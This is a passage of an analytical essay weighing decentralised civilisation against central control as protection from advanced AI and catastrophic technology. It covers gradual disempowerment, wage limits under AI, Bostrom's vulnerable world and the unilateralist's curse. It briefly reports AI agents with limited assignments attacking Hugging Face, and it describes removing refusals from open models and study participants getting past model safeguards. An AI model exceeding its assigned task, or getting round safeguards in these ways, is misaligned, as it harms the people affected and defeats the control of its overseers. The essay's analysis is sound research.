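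*Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), a revision of that chapter, offers two main kinds of evidence that civilisation works this way. Violent deaths have fallen relative to population since prehistoric times. The share of people living on less than $1.90 a day has also fallen, from about nine in ten around 1820 to one in ten in 2015. The original chapter acknowledges that some scholars think the peace since 1945 may be only a gap between major wars. The fall in poverty is harder to dispute, but voluntary exchange can't explain all progress. Literacy, another of the chapter's examples, rose partly because governments forced parents to send their children to school.

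### A direction but no goal

A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and an agent with one tries to make the score as high as possible. Peterson and colleagues say civilisation has no utility function, only a tropism, a tendency to grow in a certain direction. Plants grow towards light without planning to. Similarly, people who make mutually beneficial deals tend to move the world towards states that more of them prefer. *Gaming the Future* calls this tendency "paretotropism".

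Proponents see civilisation's lack of a goal as a safety feature. Anyone who builds a single all-powerful AI has to choose its goal, and a mistake could be permanent, as in the paperclip maximiser thought experiment. Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is good, and they may not agree before such an AI is built. A civilisation doesn't need an answer, because people with different values can still share infrastructure, as when a monastery and a casino buy electricity from the same power station.

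They compare the search for the perfect goal with the old question of who should rule. They say political philosophy advanced when people began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler.

These are strong objections to writing down one goal for everyone, but a system without a goal can still be dangerous, as an epidemic is. The Harvard Gazette reports that Weyl, whose view of superintelligence is similar, compares it with the Gaia hypothesis, which treats life on Earth as part of a self-regulating system. Such a system can carry on after most of its species die out. Civilisation is safe for people only if they can refuse a bad offer, they have something that others want, and other people's deals don't do them too much harm.

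### Who loses from voluntary exchange

Suppose Alice sells Bob coal instead of a bicycle. Each still gains $25, but the smoke does ten cents' worth of damage to each of a thousand neighbours, so the traders' combined gain of $50 comes with $100 of harm to others. Peterson and colleagues allow for this by saying that exchange moves the world in Pareto-preferred directions "imperfectly". Duettmann accepts that pollution still harms people and other species, but notes that sulphur dioxide pollution is falling and credits competition and digitalisation. In the United States, however, much of the fall followed a 1990 law that set a compulsory cap on emissions from power stations and let companies trade permits under it.

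The smoke violates the neighbours' consent only if they have a right to clean air. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* accepts that the meaning of "voluntary" is open to negotiation. This makes it hard to use voluntary exchange as the test of a good society, because every exchange starts from whatever rights people already have. Abolishing slavery was not Pareto-preferred, because slaveholders lost by it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

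Exchange also does little for anyone with nothing to trade. Babies and people too ill to work depend on relatives, charities and taxpayers. Peterson and colleagues say that civilisation serves people's interests through exchange only if they can contribute skill or capital.

Animals are the hardest case. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but people don't pay them for it and have cleared much of their forest. Foresight Institute attributes the atrocities people commit against animals to the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species. That seems true, but people never built such a framework because they could take what they wanted without one. Foresight Institute hopes that humans will do better than animals have, because they can set the boundaries before more intelligent beings arrive, but someone would have to enforce those boundaries afterwards.

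Finally, in some races everyone makes a sensible choice and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a hundred students compete for ten university places, and each can improve their chances by spending 200 hours practising for an exam that teaches nothing useful. If they all practise equally hard, the same ten get in and the group has lost 20,000 hours. They practise anyway because any student who stopped alone would fall behind.

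*Gaming the Future* discusses many problems of this kind, including higher education, and its remedy is usually a better agreement. For example, a buyer who doesn't trust an anonymous seller can put the money in escrow, so that the seller receives it only on proof of delivery. In the Swiss canton of Valais, villagers share streams, and each user does a few days' maintenance work a year in return. But those villages are small and mountains keep outsiders away, and the book admits that a whole civilisation can't easily expel people who break the rules.

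The chapter also offers some consolation: a society that fails to solve such a problem is still choosing among Pareto-preferred paths, even if it chooses badly. That isn't true of the exam, where all hundred students end up worse off than if none had practised. A race between AI developers could have the same structure and much higher stakes.

The first two steps therefore hold in a weaker form than the argument needs. Civilisation solves problems that no individual can, and it mostly serves people who have something to trade and whose neighbours can't easily harm them. It may be fair to call civilisation "broadly aligned" today, but there is much less reason to expect it to keep serving people who lose their bargaining power.

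### Many AI systems instead of one

Moving from the claim that civilisation is aligned to a policy for AI requires further argument. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that one AI is more likely to pull ahead suddenly than gradually, and that a sudden lead would be more dangerous. Civilisation would then no longer be the most important intelligence. They argue, however, that anyone able to give such an AI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could deploy many copies for different owners with different goals.

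Those are different abilities, though. Each copy would have to serve its owner faithfully, which requires much of the same technical knowledge as giving a single AI the right goal. Spreading the copies among many owners helps, because an error in one copy would do less damage than an error in a single AI that ruled the world. But it doesn't make the copies different from each other, so if they have a hidden flaw, they could all share it.

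They also argue that civilisation has already survived contact with superintelligences, in the form of large institutions, but those have always depended on people.

### Gradual disempowerment

Even faithful AI systems could undermine the framework. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) agree with Peterson and colleagues that today's economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with what people want, but disagree about why. People partly steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but institutions also have to look after people because they can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it appears to, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

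In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and companies make things for whoever receives it.

States have also needed their citizens as taxpayers, educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and have less need to listen to anyone else. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be similar.

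Nobody has to plan this. A company that replaces its staff with AI can charge less than one that doesn't, and its customers welcome the lower prices. Governments that automate their armies gain an advantage over those that don't. Every AI system involved could do exactly what its owner asked. Each of these steps may be a voluntary transaction, which is a problem for Peterson and colleagues because such transactions are supposed to keep civilisation aligned.

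Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or housing because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy.

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) imagines how an economy could gradually stop serving human customers. In its example, a battery company replaces its inventor and its chief executive with software and its workers with robots. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. In the extreme case, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to mine steel, with no human customers.

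Alexander doubted this would happen except by accident. The earliest companies exist to sell to people, later ones to sell to those companies, and human investors should remain at the end of every chain of ownership. But small distortions can build up along a chain. If each of a hundred layers preserves 99 per cent of the previous layer's goals, only about 37 per cent of the original goals remain.

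Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving people the money, would move the problem to the state. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on its payments, which would shift power from them to the government. They also doubt that the economy, the state and culture would restrain one another, since a company can use its wealth to influence both politicians and public opinion.

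Dependence can't be the whole reason governments behave well. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the incentives that produced them, although Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police its streets. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. If AI stopped short of replacing most workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. There is little sign of a stop so far, so it seems unwise to rely on one, or on governments continuing to behave well out of habit once they no longer need human labour.

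### Comparative advantage and the ten-cent wage

The book's chapter on AI has an answer from economics. Even if AI systems become better than people at everything, they may still gain by trading with them, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a person and an AI system can each produce the following in an hour:

| | Reports | Timetables |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 |
| AI system | 100 | 10 |

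The AI is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to make one timetable, it could write ten reports. A person could write only one report in the time they take to make a timetable. If ten people switch from reports to timetables for an hour, the AI can spend that hour writing reports instead of making timetables. The number of timetables stays the same, and there are 90 more reports.

This shows that there is something useful for people to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on. If anyone can rent the AI for $1 an hour, it makes timetables for ten cents each. A person takes an hour to make one, so an employer who only wants the timetable will pay them at most ten cents an hour. The person is right to choose timetables, because writing reports would earn only one cent an hour. But 3,000 hours of work a year would bring in $300.

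The wage can be much higher if AI capacity is scarce. Suppose every available AI system is busy, and each extra report sells for $5. An hour of AI time is then worth $500, so having the AI make a timetable costs $50. A person could charge nearly $50 for an hour's work, provided customers value timetables that highly.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that such jobs are possible, though not certain, however good AI becomes. His argument could hold even as AI gets cheaper to run, because AI's time could stay expensive if people keep finding valuable new uses for it.

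How long that could last depends on how quickly companies can build more capacity. Competition tends to push the rental price towards the cost of supplying another hour, which in the example would bring the limit on wages back to ten cents. If prices fell fourfold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate for computing costs, a $50 limit would reach ten cents in about four and a half years.

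Scarcity also has a disadvantage for people. If AI capacity is scarce because electricity or land is scarce, people have to bid against AI companies for things they need to live. Higher wages would not help much if rent and food prices rose faster. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that the theory of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that strong AI would break.

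Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion. If AI can fully substitute for labour, the cost of running an AI worker probably sets the lowest wage, and that cost is likely to be less than a person needs to survive. Technological progress might maintain or raise wages for a time, but Epoch AI expects this to become harder in the long run. A reader commenting on *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that there will always be a productive task for a person, but that wages can be arbitrarily low if people and AI systems are substitutes.

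The limit may not apply to work that customers want a human to do. Few people would watch robots play football just because they played better, and some patients will want a human nurse. In those cases, an AI that does the same job for ten cents is not a substitute. But customers need income to pay for this work, and most people today get theirs from wages.

### The authors' replies

Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to have little or no economic value once AI surpasses people in general, so they conclude that people will need to rely on capital rather than wages. Even a small amount could become valuable if the economy grew rapidly. If the economy doubled every year and investments kept pace, $10,000 would become more than $10 million in ten years.

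To give everyone some capital, they revive Inheritance Day, a proposal from Drexler's 1986 book. Everyone alive on a chosen day would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of each share and release it gradually, because few people have experience of managing such an asset. The authors prefer this to redistribution because it takes nothing from existing owners. As a precedent, they mention Poland, where 27 million people received vouchers when the government privatised state companies.

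The authors admit that nobody knows how to divide space into equal shares, but enforcement is a more serious problem. A claim to an asteroid is worthless unless whoever reaches it first respects the claim, and the first to arrive would probably be a machine. Polish voucher holders could rely on Polish courts, but owners of space would need something similar that worked across the solar system. That sounds a lot like the central authority the authors want to avoid.

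Capital also doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, though, and many people would find that kind of relative disempowerment tolerable, as long as the new powers continued to respect property.

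The chapter on AI suggests strengthening the human position instead of weakening AI systems. People might use AI assistants, or improve their own minds with biotechnology and neurotechnology. This could keep them useful for longer, and a good AI negotiator might protect them from bad deals. But an employer will pay for a person with an AI assistant only if the pair does better than the assistant alone, and in chess, programs no longer need human partners. The chapter also doesn't explain how enhanced humans would keep up with software that developers can redesign and copy much faster than anyone can change a brain.

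*Iterate the Game* proposes making human arrangements so useful that vastly greater intelligences would expect to do better by following them than by overthrowing them. It also predicts that competition would push most workers, human or not, towards earning only enough to subsist. It argues that this need not involve suffering, and that people who prefer a slower life could live in pockets of surplus.

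Those pockets would depend entirely on their neighbours' respect for property. AI systems might respect contracts and property rights among themselves without extending them to people, much as humans respect one another's land but ignore the claims of the orangutans living on it. They could leave humans out of the framework without overthrowing it. The argument includes no real answer to this possibility, which seems to be its weakest point.

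### Superintelligence as a set of services

Drexler suggests instead that there may be no powerful new players to persuade. Most AI systems today perform a particular service, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler thinks AI could become superintelligent while remaining a collection of such services. AI research consists largely of narrow technical tasks, so AI systems could automate those too. They would then provide what Drexler calls "the service of developing new services". The collection would improve quickly without any one agent rewriting itself and pursuing aims of its own.

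According to Peterson and colleagues, Drexler proposed in 2015 to apply machine superintelligence only to specific problems, and to avoid creating a single general agent at least until someone had solved AI safety. A system that designs a vaccine and then stops has less opportunity to seek power than one with a permanent goal and control of a laboratory.

*Gaming the Future* uses this picture to support its own, but the two don't fit perfectly. A service has customers and an owner, whereas a player in the book's sense makes deals for itself. The book also predicts that specialised AI systems will develop goals they care about for their own sake. If that happened, some of Drexler's services would become players, and people would again have to rely on them to respect the framework.

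Limiting a system's task may not be enough to keep it within its role. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had each received only a limited assignment. Businesses have a strong incentive to buy agents that can run a whole project, since otherwise someone has to choose the services and combine the results. Drexler's approach would probably need rules about what developers may build, or customers willing to give up some convenience.

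If it worked, it would greatly reduce the danger of AI systems taking over, but it would do much less for people's bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on AI systems having goals of their own. A timetable service that charges ten cents would limit wages just as an independent agent would. The services' owners would collect the income, and the state could tax them and stop depending on everyone else.

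## The argument for central control of dangerous technology

A civilisation with nobody in charge has to survive whatever its members decide to do. Ours has survived so far, perhaps because the most destructive weapons happen to be hard to make. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what would happen if such a weapon turned out to be easy to make, or if powerful states had good reason to use one.

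### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball.

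The formal version adds an important condition. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
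- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't think a vulnerable world is necessarily doomed, since an affordable defence might turn up later.

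### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the danger would come from individuals. People sometimes call this worry "small kills all". The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

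In the scenario Bostrom calls "safe first strike", the danger comes from states. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, partly because submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped retaliation, and each would have had reason to strike before the other. Scholars disagree about how dangerous the real Cold War was. One estimate Bostrom cites puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50%, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk was always very low.

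In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so the world might warm by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. The ordinary behaviour of millions of people would cause this, without any fanatics or generals. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half the world into a private act that is ruinous when that many people do it.

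The last kind is an accident, such as "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Central control offers little protection against such accidents. By definition, the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly, so a world authority might well have approved the experiment too.

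### Why policing and global governance

Bostrom doubts that restricting technology or changing people's motives could do enough to prevent catastrophe. Halting technological development would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, which he would count as a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is more realistic, but if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, this only delays the danger.

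Reducing the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk only slightly. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and ten thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the original number would have been enough and half of it would not be. There are four tenfold ranges, and a factor of two spans about 0.3 of one, so the chance of this is about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom guesses that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 per cent.

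Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and punishment doesn't deter people who expect to die. Controlling materials works for a rare one like uranium but wouldn't work for one as common as glass. The remaining options are to stop people before they act and to make states cooperate. Some dangers require both. A government with perfect control over its citizens can still start a war, and a treaty against a deadly pathogen does little good if one country refuses to monitor its laboratories.

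Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI software interprets the recordings in real time. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. He calculates that monitoring everyone alive at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

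Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose, and he gives no verdict on whether such a system would be good overall. He endorses the narrower claim that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it, including the danger that a world government becomes a single point of failure. The argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. It doesn't require that power to be legitimate. Bostrom says one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

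His argument about timing comes much closer to a recommendation than the freedom tag does. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger could explain a new weapon overnight. States are slow too. The superpowers never got rid of their nuclear weapons, although doing so could have saved more than $10 trillion. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" but says the risk might still be worth taking.

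### Well-meaning people who act alone

Well-meaning people can cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine vaccine researchers who accidentally create a dangerous virus. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

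If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a hundred people and a p of 1 per cent, P is about 63 per cent, as in the earlier example of a hundred holders who might misuse a weapon. But here everyone is trying to do the right thing, so screening out malicious people would not help.

In the model, each person estimates the value of a project and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If V* is the true value and F is the cumulative distribution of people's errors, each person goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With five people, at least one would do so 58 per cent of the time, but a majority would approve the project only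 3 per cent of the time.

This is the reverse of Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. Extra people improve a crowd's average judgement, but they also make its most extreme judgement more extreme. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that auctions have the same problem. Everybody else thought the item was worth less than the winner did, so the winner may have paid too much.

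In one of the clearer historical cases, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, few of which involve a central authority. People can share their evidence, though sometimes the evidence is what they should keep secret. They can also set a higher threshold for acting on their own judgement. In one version of the model, when four people are able to act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be at least as large as the typical error. Or they can defer to the group even when they disagree with it, by obeying existing laws, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the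 58 per cent in the example back down to 16 per cent.

Scientists have shown this kind of restraint without a central controller. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. But those scientists knew one another and were willing to wait. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a case where five countries are able to cool the climate, and a norm of deference can't stop the one that says it will go ahead however the others vote.

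Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken pessimist can block a good project, as with the ten vaccine laboratories. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has this power. A majority vote is usually the better compromise, but a stricter rule makes sense for a weapon, where wrongly going ahead is much worse than wrongly waiting.

The main objection is that people who ignored their peers have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case, and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) calls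 it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. It also admits that deference could help groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, stay together.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than failed ones. Past scholars may also have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to offset that bias. A vote on Ellsberg's leak could also have included the public. The objection seems right about ideas, since other people can refute a bad theory after its author publishes it, but it is much weaker for the release of a virus or a rabbit, which nobody can undo.

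### How far dangerous ability has spread

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If using a weapon took training that only one person in a thousand had, and trained people were as likely as anyone else to belong to the residual, about eight of the 8,000 could use it. If anyone with a laptop could use it, all 8,000 could. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but the example shows why the risk depends so much on whether AI can replace training.

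AI makes expertise cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $200 in six years, compared with $250,000 under the fourfold estimate mentioned earlier.

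The rate varies a lot by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 a year on another. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which measures the ability to build a weapon.

AI companies can also withhold dangerous help only temporarily. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. Anyone can alter an open-weight model on their own computer, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

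AI has helped novices much less with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

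This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but the models date from mid-2025 and are well out of date.

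AI helps novices far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information.

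Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They have treated some leading models as having reached these thresholds as a precaution, so this doesn't show that a novice could build such a weapon.

Knowledge is therefore spreading quickly, and practical skill more slowly. If advice is a fifth of a project's cost and equipment is the rest, free advice cuts the cost by only 20 per cent. Software attacks require very little besides thinking, so the ability to launch them probably spreads fastest. But they have never come close to killing 15 per cent of the world's population, and defenders can use the same AI to repair the flaws that attackers exploit.

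### Luck and the urn

Bostrom says humanity has avoided a black ball because "We have just been lucky". This is hard to test, since people may have been lucky with an urn full of black balls or the urn may contain none. A long record of survival can't easily settle the question, because nobody would be left to record a catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay criticising Bostrom's hypothesis, questions such anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist to observe anything. It points out that "average" and "common" are not well defined in an infinite set, so these arguments would have to change if the universe is infinite. That may weaken one reason for discounting the record of survival, but the record is still short for technologies such as engineered pathogens.

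The urn is also a poor model of research. Inventions affect one another, as when a vaccine makes an earlier discovery less dangerous. Bostrom accepts this and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour, and elastic bands that pull several out together. But if researchers can often recognise a black ball by touch, there is less need for a system that watches everyone.

The hypothesis is also hard to disprove as defined. It predicts devastation unless civilisation "sufficiently" leaves its present condition, so if civilisation survived a dangerous technology with modest reforms, a defender could say that those reforms were sufficient. The hypothesis is most useful as a prompt to ask who could use each technology, what they would gain, and what would stop them.

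### One controller or no lone users

The case against letting anyone decide alone to use a catastrophic weapon is very strong, but it doesn't show that one body should control all such weapons. A majority vote among five parties removes most of the unilateralist's curse without putting one of them in charge of the others.

Giving a weapon to a single owner may not end independent possession. Bostrom mentions Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for much of the Cold War, American commanders several ranks below the president had authority to launch nuclear weapons. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. A government that wants to prevent unauthorised use still has to divide control among its officials.

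Individuals are easier to deal with than states, because each government can ban private possession on its own territory. The difficulty arises when a government refuses to do so. States have sometimes solved such problems by treaty. The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government to enforce it. Nuclear disarmament has gone much less well. The ozone problem was easier because substitutes for the chemicals were available and no country's survival depended on keeping them.

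How much central power the danger justifies therefore depends on whether people can foresee it. If the black balls are a few recognisable technologies, separate agreements could cover each one, with powers limited to that technology. Bostrom wants a general ability to deal with any black ball, which is far more demanding. A body able to make any state give up any technology would be very close to a singleton.

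For AI, the lag between the leading models and those that run on a home computer provides some warning. If it stays at about a year, governments would have roughly that long to act after a dangerous ability appeared in a leading model, provided the developer noticed it and told them. That is enough time to tighten the rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, but probably not to negotiate a new treaty, so Bostrom seems right that at least some of the machinery has to exist beforehand.

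## The argument against a single controller

A body strong enough to take any dangerous technology away from any state would itself be dangerous. Critics give several reasons for this, and a constitution that addressed one might not address the others.

### A single point of failure

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares governments to people with moods. Someone whose mood changes every month must go about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal mood to live to 83. For a government, a suicidal mood includes any spell of bad judgement that ends in ruin, whether or not anyone intends it. When one power among many ruins itself, others take over its place and resources, but no other power would exist to replace a world government.

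The danger is small in any one year. A reader commenting at Overcoming Bias applied a human suicide rate of about 13 per 100,000 a year to a world government. At that rate, the government would have a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Another reader replied that elections slow down swings in mood, because a new mood has to last for years before people who share it control a legislature.

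Having several powers helps only if none can destroy all the others. If nine states could each end civilisation alone, and each had the same small chance of doing so, the total risk would be about nine times that of a single government. Hanson's reasoning is therefore an argument against states independently holding the worst weapons, as well as against a single owner.

### Who would want the job

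Great power also attracts people who want to abuse it. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* calls this adverse selection: the greater the power, the harder people compete for it, and the less likely they are all to mean well. If five of a hundred candidates for an office would abuse it, and each of the five tries hard enough to be ten times as likely to win as any of the other 95, one of the five wins 34 per cent of the time. Even an honest winner becomes a target for blackmail.

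National governments have the same problem, and many of them are fairly decent, so screening can work. It probably works worst for an agency whose powers are secret, because voters can't judge how the agency uses them.

### Tyranny without neighbours

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions starved. Succession changed both regimes. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets.

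Caplan thinks the new leaders moderated their policies largely because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can hide the outside world from its officials, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because its officials would have no other society to compare it with and it could stagnate safely. Caplan expects better surveillance to matter less than technology that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters or drugs that keep a dictator alive.

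He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. These figures imply that he gives unification at most a 20 per cent chance. He acknowledges that they are guesses, and in Bet On It he adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over the idea.

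Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, but that if it later went bad, no free countries would be left to act as a safety valve. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere else to go.

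Lock-in requires a government that is good at staying in power. Hanson concedes in *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, that existing forms of government don't seem able to run a whole world, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. The danger would come from a competent government with bad aims. Caplan also accepts that a small risk of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. He and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about how likely the other catastrophes are.

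### Striking before the takeover

A state that expects a rival to take over the world has a reason to attack while it still can. Foresight Institute thinks even an attempt to create a single controller could be fatal, because several of the states that might resist have nuclear weapons.

Timing determines how strong this incentive is. In a draft paper about rival AI systems, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out when a leader can defeat a follower. The leader succeeds if

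attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the follower is 15 days behind and needs three days to prepare its defence. An attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late, but one that takes six days succeeds. The same arithmetic applies to states, and a government that expects to lose such a race may prefer to use the weapons it already has.

In AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler illustrates the choice between defence and domination with numbers. If two powers both settle for defence, each gets 95 points. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each could end up anywhere between those extremes. Drexler thinks well-informed states that trusted each other would choose defence. But with these numbers, a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain five points by cheating. Trust is therefore not enough, and much depends on the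 inspections Drexler also proposes, which would have to reveal cheating before it succeeded.

This objection applies to the transition to a single controller, not to life under an established one. It is also much weaker if states join by choice. European countries have given up a good deal of sovereignty to the European Union without anyone going to war to prevent it, and Britain was able to leave.

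### Local knowledge and slow correction

A central body often learns about a problem later than the people dealing with it, and its mistakes affect everyone. Buterin's *d/acc* gives three examples from the Covid pandemic. Research funded by several governments may have caused it, the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination led to a political backlash.

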